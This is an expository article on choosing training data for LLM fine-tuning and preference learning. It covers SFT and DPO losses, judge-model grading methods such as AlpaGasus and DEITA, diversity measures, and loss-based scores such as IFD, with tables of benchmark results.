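# Choosing training data for fine-tuning and preference learning in large language models

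## The selection problem and its vocabulary

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller body of text that shapes how it answers. Fine-tuning usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In preference learning, it trains on comparisons, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two answers. Data selection means choosing which examples to train on and, where labels cost money, which comparisons to pay for.

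### An example answer and a comparison

A single SFT example can be very plain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, took the title of a wikiHow article, "How to cook an omelette?", as the prompt and the body of the article as the answer. During training the model assigns a probability to each token of that answer, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The loss is the average surprise over the $T$ tokens of the answer $y$:

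$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \frac{\log(1/p_1) + \log(1/p_2) + \dots + \log(1/p_T)}{T}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the answer, $p_2$ the probability that it gives to the second, and so on, while $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The prompt supplies context, but the loss is usually not computed on its tokens. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil model, explains that this is because the model is meant to write replies rather than predict what users type.

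Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{\ell}$; a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. A basic training step multiplies the gradient by a small number $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \ell$. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the resources each step needs by training fewer parameters. It freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

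Preference data instead records which of two answers a labeller prefers. Suppose a labeller sees the omelette question with two answers, one giving the heat, the quantities and the moment to fold, the other saying only that omelettes are easy. The labeller marks the first as better. The prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ form a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert ones.

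To learn from pairs, one needs some account of where the labels come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that only the difference in scores matters:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 higher, its chance rises to 73%. A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build one by adding a layer that outputs a single number to the SFT model, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

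Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with this loss for each pair:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The quantity $g(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference, and the loss falls when the preferred answer gains more than the rejected one. The update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. At the first step, the model and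 the reference are identical, so every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$, and the DPO loss cannot yet be used to rank pairs.

The same text can be a poor SFT example and a useful half of a preference pair. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that continued SFT on answers written by Qwen3 32B lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing those answers with answers from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and training the same model with DPO raised the average to 72.9. An example's value therefore depends on the training method and the model as well as on the text.

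### The objective

Let $D$ be the candidate pool, meaning all the examples from which one may select, and let the budget $B$ be the number one may keep. Write $\theta_S$ for the parameters after training on a subset $S$. The task is to find

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \le B} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_T}\big[\ell(\theta_S; z)\big]$$

where $P_T$ is the distribution of examples in the target task. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, use this form with the size fixed at exactly $B$. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, allow any size up to the limit, and also study a version in which the budget counts the compute spent on selecting as well as on training.

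We cannot observe $P_T$ directly, so methods replace the expectation with the average loss over a query set, a small set of examples of the target task that guide the selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes tens to hundreds of examples, taken from a validation split if the task has one.

The standard objective leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, loss is only a stand-in for the quality of answers. When Zhou and colleagues trained their model for longer, its perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while ChatGPT graded its responses as better, so they chose checkpoints by hand. Nayak and colleagues found that the subset with the lowest loss on the query set did not always give the best test score. Second, the objective ignores length. In the *LIMA* training set, wikiHow supplied a fifth of the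 examples but nearly half of the tokens, because its articles are long. Two subsets with the same number of examples may therefore need very different amounts of compute to train on.

Researchers select data for three different aims, and the symbols mean different things under each. Some want a smaller set that makes a model better at following instructions of any kind. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this aim, along with lower training costs. There is no query set in this case, so a method needs a general criterion for what makes a good example. Others have a specific target task, such as grade-school mathematics, and use a query set to represent it. A third group wants to spend less on human labels. Their pool holds prompts or pairs of answers that nobody has judged yet, and $B$ is the number of judgements bought rather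 than the number of training examples. The rule for choosing the next item to label has to work without its label. A method that works well for one aim may not work for the others, so a reported gain is hard to interpret without knowing which aim the test measured.

### Why methods score one example at a time

Exact search would mean training a model on every allowed subset and comparing the results. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100. For choosing 10,000 from 200,000, a typical size in selection research, the number of ways is more than 17,000 digits long. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) prove in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* that the problem is APX-hard, so unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best subset in every case.

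Unlimited computing power would not always help either. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) constructs a dataset with as many rare subgroups as training examples. Someone who knew which rare groups would matter at test time could choose a small, accurate subset by keeping only the examples those groups need. But a selector working from the training data and a validation set of comparable size cannot reliably find that subset, and its error stays above a fixed constant. The dataset is a deliberate worst case, though real text commonly has a long tail of rare material.

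Nearly every practical method therefore scores each example by itself, sorts the pool, and keeps the top $B$. Yin and Rush list the assumptions usually used to justify this shortcut: performance never falls as the set grows, each new example helps less the more there are already (submodularity), and the validation data resemble the test data. These assumptions do not fully justify it. After each pick, the classical greedy algorithm for submodular problems recomputes how much each remaining candidate would add, whereas most selection methods score only once. Scoring once is exact only if the value of a set is the sum of the values of its members.

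Duplicates show why it is not. If two identical examples both score highly, the second adds almost nothing once the first is in, as *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (2025) points out, yet a ranking puts them side by side at the top. Writing $u(S)$ for the improvement that training on $S$ brings, one can measure the interaction of two examples as

$$\varphi_{ij} = u(\{i,j\}) - u(\{i\}) - u(\{j\})$$

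The interaction is negative when the two overlap and positive when they help each other. In a real instruction-tuning pool, Zhang and colleagues found redundancy within domains such as mathematics and code, and substantial gains from combining domains. The positive interactions are also a problem for the theory, because a submodular function cannot have them.

The damage can be large. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected data by influence, the estimated change in loss on a target when a given example joins the training set. For small image classifiers, the most influential examples came from only a few classes, and these sets did worse than random ones. Standard influence selection also did worse than random selection when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They then reduced each candidate's score by its overlap with the examples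 already chosen, and this method did best on five of seven tasks.

Other repairs take less computation. Zhang and colleagues first decide how many examples to take from each domain, then rank examples within domains, and report a relative improvement of 20 to 54% over eight other methods. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) fills half of the set with top-scoring examples and the other half at random. Its scores estimate what an example adds to a random collection, so a set made only of top-scoring examples departs from the conditions under which the scores are valid. The half-random version did better than the version with only top-scoring examples in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups and worse in the other two, so neither was clearly better.

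### The random baseline

A selection method has to beat a random sample of the same size, and there are two ways to draw one. An unbalanced sample gives every example in the pool the same chance of being chosen. A balanced sample takes equal numbers from each data source, and if a source runs out, Ivison and colleagues divide the rest of its share equally among the others. For example, if three sources hold 900,000, 90,000 and 10,000 examples and the budget is 60,000, an unbalanced sample will take about 54,000, 5,400 and 600 from them, while a balanced sample will take 25,000, 25,000 and 10,000.

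The difference matters for judging published results. Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 random examples from a pool of 200,000 in which two sources, FLAN and Open Orca, dominate:

| Sample | AlpacaEval (chat) | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 18.4 | 83.5 | 40.9 |
| Balanced | 33.2 | 80.6 | 42.2 |

Balancing the sources alone, without scoring any examples, nearly doubled the chat score but lowered the reading comprehension score by about three points. A method that beats only the unbalanced sample on a chat benchmark may therefore have done little more than balance the sources.

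Random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds. It takes almost no computation. It keeps the proportions of the pool, so it covers common material well and doesn't accumulate near-duplicates as a ranking can. The pool is often a collection of datasets that people had already judged worth using. Larger budgets also leave less room for other methods to do better. If the budget is half of the pool, a random sample will contain about half of the examples any other method would pick.

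There is also a theoretical reason to compare selection methods with random selection. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) proves that, for classification problems with abundant data, random pruning is sound whatever process generated the data, while any score-based rule that meets mild conditions does worse than random on some distribution. The theorem does not show that such distributions are common, and a good score may still beat random selection on the data at hand. But scores have lost to random selection in experiments often enough that it is now the first comparison to look for.

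### From a thousand examples to millions

Small selected training sets became attractive largely because of a result from Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference learning. They took 750 examples from community forums, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. They also generally preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. The researchers concluded that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering.

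The smaller experiments in LIMA test selection more directly. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Increasing the filtered data up to sixteenfold brought no further gain. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions also gave better results than training on uniform "how to" questions from wikiHow, although the two sources differ in other ways too.

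This was strong evidence that careful curation can work well, but weaker evidence for automatic selection, because people had built the set by hand. The researchers said that the work was hard to scale up and that the model was less robust than commercial products. With only 13 safety examples in training, the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent turns in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%, which shows that a few examples can have a large effect and that the original thousand had left out a lot.

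Developers of open models now work at a much larger scale than in 2023. Ivison and colleagues observe that selection papers typically pick about 10,000 examples, while deployed models train on hundreds of thousands to millions. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* was trained on 2,268,468 SFT examples and on preference pairs built from 200,000 prompts. The SFT data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include 3.5 million worked solutions for competitive programming alone. *Jais 3* (November 2026) describes an SFT mixture of 22.2 million examples, about 41 billion tokens, for an Arabic-centred model family.

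Developers still select data at this scale, but they often choose among whole sources. The Olmo developers first removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or wrong answers. They then trained on a base mix of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and compared the results. Nearly every source improved results on at least one test, so they kept a portion of each in the final mixture.

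## Scoring examples with a judge model

The most direct substitute for choosing examples by hand, as the LIMA researchers did, is to have a language model, called a judge model, grade each example in the candidate pool. This method needs neither a query set nor access to the model that will be trained on the data.

### The procedure

1. Write a rubric that names the property to grade, the scale and the form of the reply. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of an answer from 0 to 5 and then explain the rating. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the grade can help a person check it but cannot influence it. Asking for the explanation first lets the grade depend on it.
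2. Grade a few hundred random examples and plot the grades. If most of them fall on one or two values, revise the rubric before paying to grade the whole pool.
3. Set a threshold from the plot or, if the budget is fixed, sort the pool and keep the top $B$.
4. Remove near-duplicates. Convert each example to an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Then go down the ranking and skip any example that is too similar to one already kept. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones.
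5. Read a sample by hand, including rejected examples and some from just either side of the threshold. Finding no errors in 40 examples is still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%, so a check of this size catches only gross faults.

### AlpaGasus, InsTag and DEITA

The 52,002 answers in the Alpaca dataset came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and many were wrong or beside the point. Chen and colleagues kept those that ChatGPT graded 4.5 or higher, which left 9,229. They trained LLaMA models on this subset, and GPT-4 rated their answers above those of models trained on the full dataset and on 9,229 random examples. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter version with the same model trained on the full dataset. They preferred the filtered version on 63 of 160 prompts and the full-data version on 33, and rated the rest as ties. The 7-billion-parameter version trained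 in 14 minutes instead of 80. It scored 38.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, ahead of the model trained on the random subset (36.9) but behind the one trained on the full data (40.9).

*#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measures the complexity of prompts and the diversity of datasets, which accuracy grades do not capture. ChatGPT labels each prompt with short tags for what the user wanted. Complexity is the number of tags on a prompt, and diversity is the share of all known tags that a dataset covers. ChatGPT produced over 100,000 different tags. Dropping rare ones and merging variants such as "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve" reduced them to about 6,600. GPT-4 then checked 2,000 tagged prompts and found a wrong tag in about 4% of them. It also checked 2,000 cases that each paired one tag with several of its prompts, and found that the tag's meaning varied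 between prompts in about 13%. Three people checked 40 of these 4,000 cases and found no faults by majority vote.

Lu and colleagues sort the prompts by number of tags and go down the list, taking each prompt that adds a tag not yet covered. At the end of the list they clear the record of covered tags and start again, until they have enough prompts. From 306,044 examples with an average of 4.5 tags, they took 6,000 with an average of 16.6. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on these scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. Vicuna, which was trained on 125,000 examples, scored 6.39, but the gap is about as large as the spread between repeated gradings. Better evidence comes from controlled comparisons of ten equal-sized subsets that covered every tag but differed in average tag count. All ten did better than random samples, and scores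 tended to rise with the average tag count.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built DEITA to distinguish between examples that receive the same direct grade. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times, making it harder each time. They then had ChatGPT rank and score all six versions together. They did the same for answers, with each rewrite meant to improve the answer. They used the scores to train two small LLaMA models, one to predict a prompt's complexity $c$ and the other an answer's quality $q$. These models could score the whole pool without further calls to ChatGPT. DEITA ranks examples by the product $s = c \times q$, so a hard prompt with a poor answer ranks low. For a conversation, it adds up the scores of the turns, which favours long conversations.

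A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench when trained on 6,000 examples that DEITA selected from a pool of 300,000. It scored 5.84 with a random sample and 5.61 with examples chosen by direct ChatGPT grading, in the style of AlpaGasus. The comparison favors DEITA, because ChatGPT grading was expensive and Liu and colleagues applied it to only 50,000 examples. When they limited their own quality scorer to the same 50,000, the result was 5.85, about the same as random. Much of the gain on this pool therefore came from using a scorer cheap enough to run on all of it. On a weaker pool of 100,000 examples, the quality scorer had a clearer advantage even under the same limit, scoring 5.29 against 4.93 for random selection and 4.44 for direct grading.

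### A selection worked by hand

After sorting examples by score, DEITA goes down the list and compares each one with its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Liu and colleagues call this measure a distance and accept an example when it is below 0.9. Taken literally, that rule would accept near-copies and reject unfamiliar examples, so it makes sense only as a limit on similarity. Suppose the pool holds five examples and the budget is three, with the invented numbers in this table.

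| Example | $c$ | $q$ | $s$ | Highest similarity to a chosen example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plan a week of meals for a diabetic on a fixed budget | 5 | 5 | 25 | none chosen yet | keep |
| B: the same request, reworded | 6 | 4 | 24 | 0.96 (to A) | skip |
| C: find the bug in a sorting function | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.35 (to A) | keep |
| D: find the bug in a similar function | 3 | 6 | 18 | 0.93 (to C) | skip |
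| E: write a letter of condolence | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.41 (to A) | keep |

Selecting by score alone would give A, B and C. The filter replaces B with E, skipping D even though D's score is 50% higher than E's. This lowers the total score from 69 to 57, but the set covers three kinds of request instead of two. The result depends on the limit, since 0.95 would give A, C and D, and 0.97 would give A, B and C again.

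The source of the embeddings also affects results. Liu and colleagues took theirs from the model they were about to train, and results held up as they varied the limit between 0.8 and 0.9. Results declined markedly with a general-purpose embedding model. In a separate test with scores kept near the pool's average, the filter alone raised the MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.17.

### Diversity across the whole set

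A similarity limit removes copies, but it would still accept three thousand different debugging prompts. One way to control the overall mix is to cluster the embeddings and take the best-graded examples from each cluster. Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Tags to Trees* that it is hard to tell whether the texts in a cluster share a subject or only a writing style.

Some evidence suggests that breadth matters apart from the quality of individual examples. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, drew 36 subsets of 20,000 examples from a pool of two million. To measure coverage, they projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, divided the plane into a 500 by 500 grid and counted the occupied squares. To measure depth, they multiplied how much fine-tuning lowers an example's loss per token by the number of skills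 the example requires. Together the two measures explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out examples. Those examples came from the same pool, however, so the result shows which subsets represent that pool well, and users' requests may differ from it.

Tag coverage has a different weakness: a single poor example is enough to count a tag as covered. Information gain replaces this yes-or-no count with an amount. Niu and colleagues write the value of a set $D$ as

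$$I(D) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_{k \in D} (A e_k)_i\Big)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The vector $e_k$ has one entry per tag, equal to the example's score where the tag applies and zero elsewhere. The matrix $A$ passes part of each entry on to related tags. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, repeated examples of one tag add less and less. For example, with $\gamma = 0.85$ (a value that worked well in the paper's tests), every score set to 1 and $A$ ignored, the first example of a tag adds 1, the second 0.80, the tenth 0.61 and the hundredth 0.43. The selector greedily takes the example that adds most, then updates how much each remaining example would add.

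*MIG* (2025) used information gain to select examples from the Tulu 3 pool, a public collection of about 939,000 examples. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the selected 5% scored 1.73% higher on average across nine benchmarks than the official model trained on the whole pool. The gain was largest, at 4.59%, on benchmarks of human preference, where a judge model usually replaces human raters. Sampling took less than a hundredth of the time required by embedding-based methods.

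Tag trees make the tags finer and arrange them in levels, with "matrix decomposition", for example, under "linear algebra". Niu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write fine-grained tags. They clustered the tags, had a language model name each cluster and move misplaced members, and repeated the process on the cluster names to build the next level up. Each example's score counts towards its own tags and every category above them. They then selected 50,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool with several methods and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. The figures are average benchmark scores:

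| Selection method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.70 | 58.03 | 60.16 |
| DEITA | 45.48 | 56.78 | 59.79 |
| InsTag | 47.78 | 58.23 | 60.50 |
| MIG | 49.46 | 59.88 | 61.46 |
| Tag tree | 51.05 | 60.85 | 63.93 |

DEITA did worse than random selection at every model size, and InsTag did barely better. At 8 billion parameters, DEITA's deficit came mostly from one test of science questions, where it scored 60.0 against 80.7 for random selection. It was ahead on the preference benchmarks, so a method can improve the style of a model's answers while lowering its average score. The tree contributed little, since the same fine tags without it reached 63.52 on the largest model, so the advantage over MIG came mainly from better tags. The developers of the winning method made this comparison, so it is stronger evidence about how the older methods rank against random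 selection than about the size of the winning method's lead.

### From a plain-language request to a filter

These methods fix their criteria in advance, although a useful medical example and a useful programming example may have little in common. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DataMaster, which uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to work out the criteria from a request in ordinary language. It first divides a mixed pool into clusters and keeps those that fit the request. Next it inspects the remaining data with small scripts and writes filtering rules, such as length limits or forbidden keywords. It then ranks the examples by four measurements, most of which depend on the model to be trained, and weights each one to suit the task. Finally it writes a rubric, which might stress factual correctness for medicine and logical rigour for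 mathematics, and grades examples in batches to pick the final 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues tested DataMaster with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and six pools of mathematics, medical or programming data. Its selections did better than random ones in all 18 combinations of model and pool, by 3.5 to 9.9 points. In 12 of the 18, they also did better than the full pool, which was 2 to 41 times as large. Some of these leads are small. On one mathematics pool, a Qwen2.5 model averaged 34.3 with DataMaster's selection and 33.1 with the full pool. Two of the six tests in that average have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either adds more than half a point to the average.

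Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the strongest alternative overall. Given a selection request and told to keep costs down, it did better than DataMaster in four of the 18 combinations. DataMaster's calls to the language model cost less than $5 per task on average, excluding computing time for measurements on the model to be trained.

DataMaster never trains a model to check its choices. In other systems from 2026, an agent searches for a whole recipe. It proposes a combination of sources, filters and thresholds, trains a model on the resulting data, looks at the test scores and revises the recipe. The Olmo developers ran a small search of this kind themselves when they tried one category at a time. A search can reveal that two filters work badly together, which scores for individual examples can't show. But each recipe requires a training run, and after dozens of trials on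 one validation set, part of the best recipe's lead will be due to luck. That recipe should therefore be evaluated on a test set that wasn't used in the search.

### How judge scores go wrong

The easiest fault to spot is bunching, where many examples get the same grade, which a plot of the grades shows immediately. ChatGPT graded the Alpaca answers in half-point steps. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0, the selection grew from about 9,000 examples to 39,000, so some 30,000 examples shared the same grade. For a training set between those two sizes, the grade can't be used to choose among them. A finer scale or grading several examples side by side may help. In one example from Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT scored three increasingly demanding versions of a request for a restaurant review. It gave each version 8 out of 10 when it scored them directly, but 3, 4 and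 5 when it scored them side by side.

Side-by-side ranking can introduce a preference for length. In another printed example, the prompt asks for the title of a book about a political movement. The four answers name what appears to be the same book, but the later ones add general praise and drop part of the title. Direct grading gave each answer 4.5, while ranking gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Developers can detect this preference by comparing grades with answer lengths and having people judge pairs in which the longer answer adds nothing.

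ChatGPT had also written the longer versions, so the scale partly reflects its own criteria for improvement. If a pool mixes answers from several models, a judge that gives higher scores to its own style will select answers by source instead of quality. Comparing each source's share of the pool before and after selection will reveal this bias, as will grading a sample with another developer's judge. Chen and colleagues repeated their selection with Claude 2, and the resulting model still did better than the full-data model on three of four test sets.

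Filtering can also unintentionally remove more of one subject than of others. The AlpaGasus threshold removed 82% of all examples but 88% of those about programming, leaving 85 of 718. The model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage on 7 of 29 skills, including code generation. Counting the remaining examples in each category reveals such losses, and setting a quota for each category prevents them.

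Grades are noisy as well. To measure the noise, grade the same few hundred examples twice, with reworded prompts, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of grades. If the errors are independent, the average of $k$ gradings has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If a single grading has reliability $\rho = 0.6$, averaging three raises reliability to 0.82. Regrading only the examples near the threshold gives most of the benefit for less money, since the others are unlikely to cross it. Averaging does not remove a bias that every grading shares. Setting the judge's temperature close to zero reduces the randomness in its output, which makes grades repeatable but no more accurate.

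### Taking the longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, dispensed with the judge and took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. ChatGPT had graded most of the ones from Alpaca at only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus threshold would have thrown them out. This table compares them with the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT graded highest, by win rate (in percent) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0:

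| Model and pool | Longest answers | Highest grades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 3.16 | 2.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, Evol-Instruct | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 4.80 | 4.87 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 7.13 | 4.91 |

The longest answers won clearly in one case and narrowly in another, and lost narrowly in the other two. A judge model also grades this benchmark, so the result could reflect a bias toward long answers. Zhao and colleagues tested for this in several ways. When they prompted competing models to give answers of similar length, the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. People told to ignore length preferred it to the full-data Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons. Longer training answers were not enough on their own, however, since LIMA's were more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca answers, yet GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the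 longest Alpaca answers in 46% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28%.

Liu and colleagues had already run a similar test with a random baseline. On their weaker pool, training on the longest answers gave a score of 5.65 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.67 for their trained quality scorer and 4.93 for a random sample. On the stronger pool, selecting by length gave 5.94, compared with 6.19 for the scorer and 5.84 for a random sample. Selecting by length thus helps mainly by screening out thin answers, which are rare in a pool of good ones.

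Rewriting the chosen answers had a larger effect than choosing them. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise and then rewrite each of the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, the win rate of Llama 2 7B rose from 3.16% to 6.00%.

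## Scoring examples by the model's own loss

An answer that teaches one model a great deal may add nothing to a model that would have written it anyway. Scores based on the model's own loss reflect this difference, whereas a judge model gives an example the same grade whichever model will train on it. The simplest loss-based scores need only one or two passes of each example through the model, with no rubric, outside judge or query set.

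### Perplexity

One can compute the perplexity of each answer given its prompt, sort the pool by perplexity, and keep part of the ranking, but choosing which part is hard. The model already predicts low-perplexity answers well, so it has little to learn from them. High-perplexity answers include unfamiliar material, but also garbled text, errors, and answers to a different question.

Keeping the middle of the ranking is a compromise that had worked well for pretraining data. It did worse than random selection when Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on 50,000 of the 262,040 mathematics examples in the MathInstruct dataset. Middle-perplexity examples gave an average accuracy of 50.0% on three tests close to the training data, compared with 52.9% for random examples.

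Another problem with keeping the highest-loss examples is that a high loss may reflect the wording of the answer more than the difficulty of the task. For example, a list of rare names has a high loss whatever the prompt.

### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to remove this effect with a ratio they call instruction-following difficulty (IFD). It divides the loss on the answer given the prompt by the loss on the answer alone:

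$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\ell(\theta; x, y)}{\ell(\theta; y)}$$

Suppose an answer has a loss of 2.0 without its prompt. If the prompt lowers the loss to 0.5, the IFD is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25, and the prompt almost determines the answer. A request to correct the spelling of a sentence might have this effect. If the prompt lowers the loss only to 1.9, the IFD is 0.95, and the prompt barely helps the model predict the answer. An IFD above 1 means the prompt made the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the prompt and answer don't match.

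Li and colleagues discard examples that score above 1 and keep the highest-scoring of the rest. Like LIMA, they assume that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. If a prompt already lowers the loss a lot, the model can follow that instruction, but it may still have something to learn from examples where the loss drops less.

Before scoring, they give the model a short warm-up so it can make some use of prompts. They sort the prompts into 100 clusters, take 10 examples from each, and train the model on these 1,000 for one epoch (one pass through the data). In their tests, 300 examples worked about as well. Without a warm-up, the scores were less useful, but training on the top-scoring 10% still gave a better model than training on the full dataset.

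With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 5% of Alpaca beat the official Alpaca model. Three people compared the two on 100 prompts and preferred the model trained on selected data on 49 and the official model on 26. Random subsets of 5 to 15% and the examples with the highest loss gave worse models than the full dataset, and the examples with the lowest IFD gave the worst. However, the selected data lowered the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, from 41.7 to 36.5.

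The most common requests were to write or generate a story in the top 5% of examples by IFD, and to rewrite or edit a sentence in the bottom 5%. Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that a request for a story has countless good answers, so it cannot determine the wording of any one of them, however well the model follows instructions. Length probably matters too. Late in a long answer, the preceding text already gives the model most of the context it needs, so the prompt adds little and the ratio moves towards 1. Some of IFD's advantage may therefore come from selecting long answers.

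A high IFD can reflect noise as well as difficulty, because a wrong or off-topic answer is also hard to predict from its prompt. Such an answer usually shares some vocabulary with the prompt, which keeps its IFD below 1, so the cut-off removes only gross mismatches. *T-SHIRT* (2025) tries to refine the score by computing IFD on selected tokens, and some examples with a high ordinary IFD then score low. Having a judge model check the highest-ranked examples for errors before training is a precaution that takes less compute.

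There are also two versions of IFD in use. Several later papers, including *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), divide perplexities instead of losses. Because perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, this version depends on the difference between the two losses:

$$\frac{e^{\ell(\theta;x,y)}}{e^{\ell(\theta;y)}} = e^{\,\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta;y)}$$

The cut-off at 1 means the same for the loss ratio and the perplexity ratio, but the two can rank examples differently. An example whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 has a loss ratio of 0.50 and a perplexity ratio of 0.82. For one whose loss falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the ratios are 0.60 and 0.37. The second example therefore ranks higher by loss ratio but lower by perplexity ratio. A threshold other than 1 taken from one paper may be wrong for another paper's code if the two use different ratios.

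### Small models as stand-ins

Computing IFD with a large model takes time. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, as a proxy to select data for LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion. The small model's losses are much higher, but selection depends only on the order of the examples. The rank correlation between the small and large models' IFD scores, where 1 means identical order, was 0.68 to 0.80 on three datasets. The rankings matched less closely at the very top. The two models' top 5% of examples overlapped by 24 to 42%, compared with 5% expected by chance.

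This table shows how LLaMA-2 7B performed after training on different selections from Alpaca. GPT-4 compared each model with one trained on the full dataset. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score above 1 means the selection beat the full dataset.

| Selection method | 5% of pool | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
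| IFD from GPT-2 | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| IFD from LLaMA-2 7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

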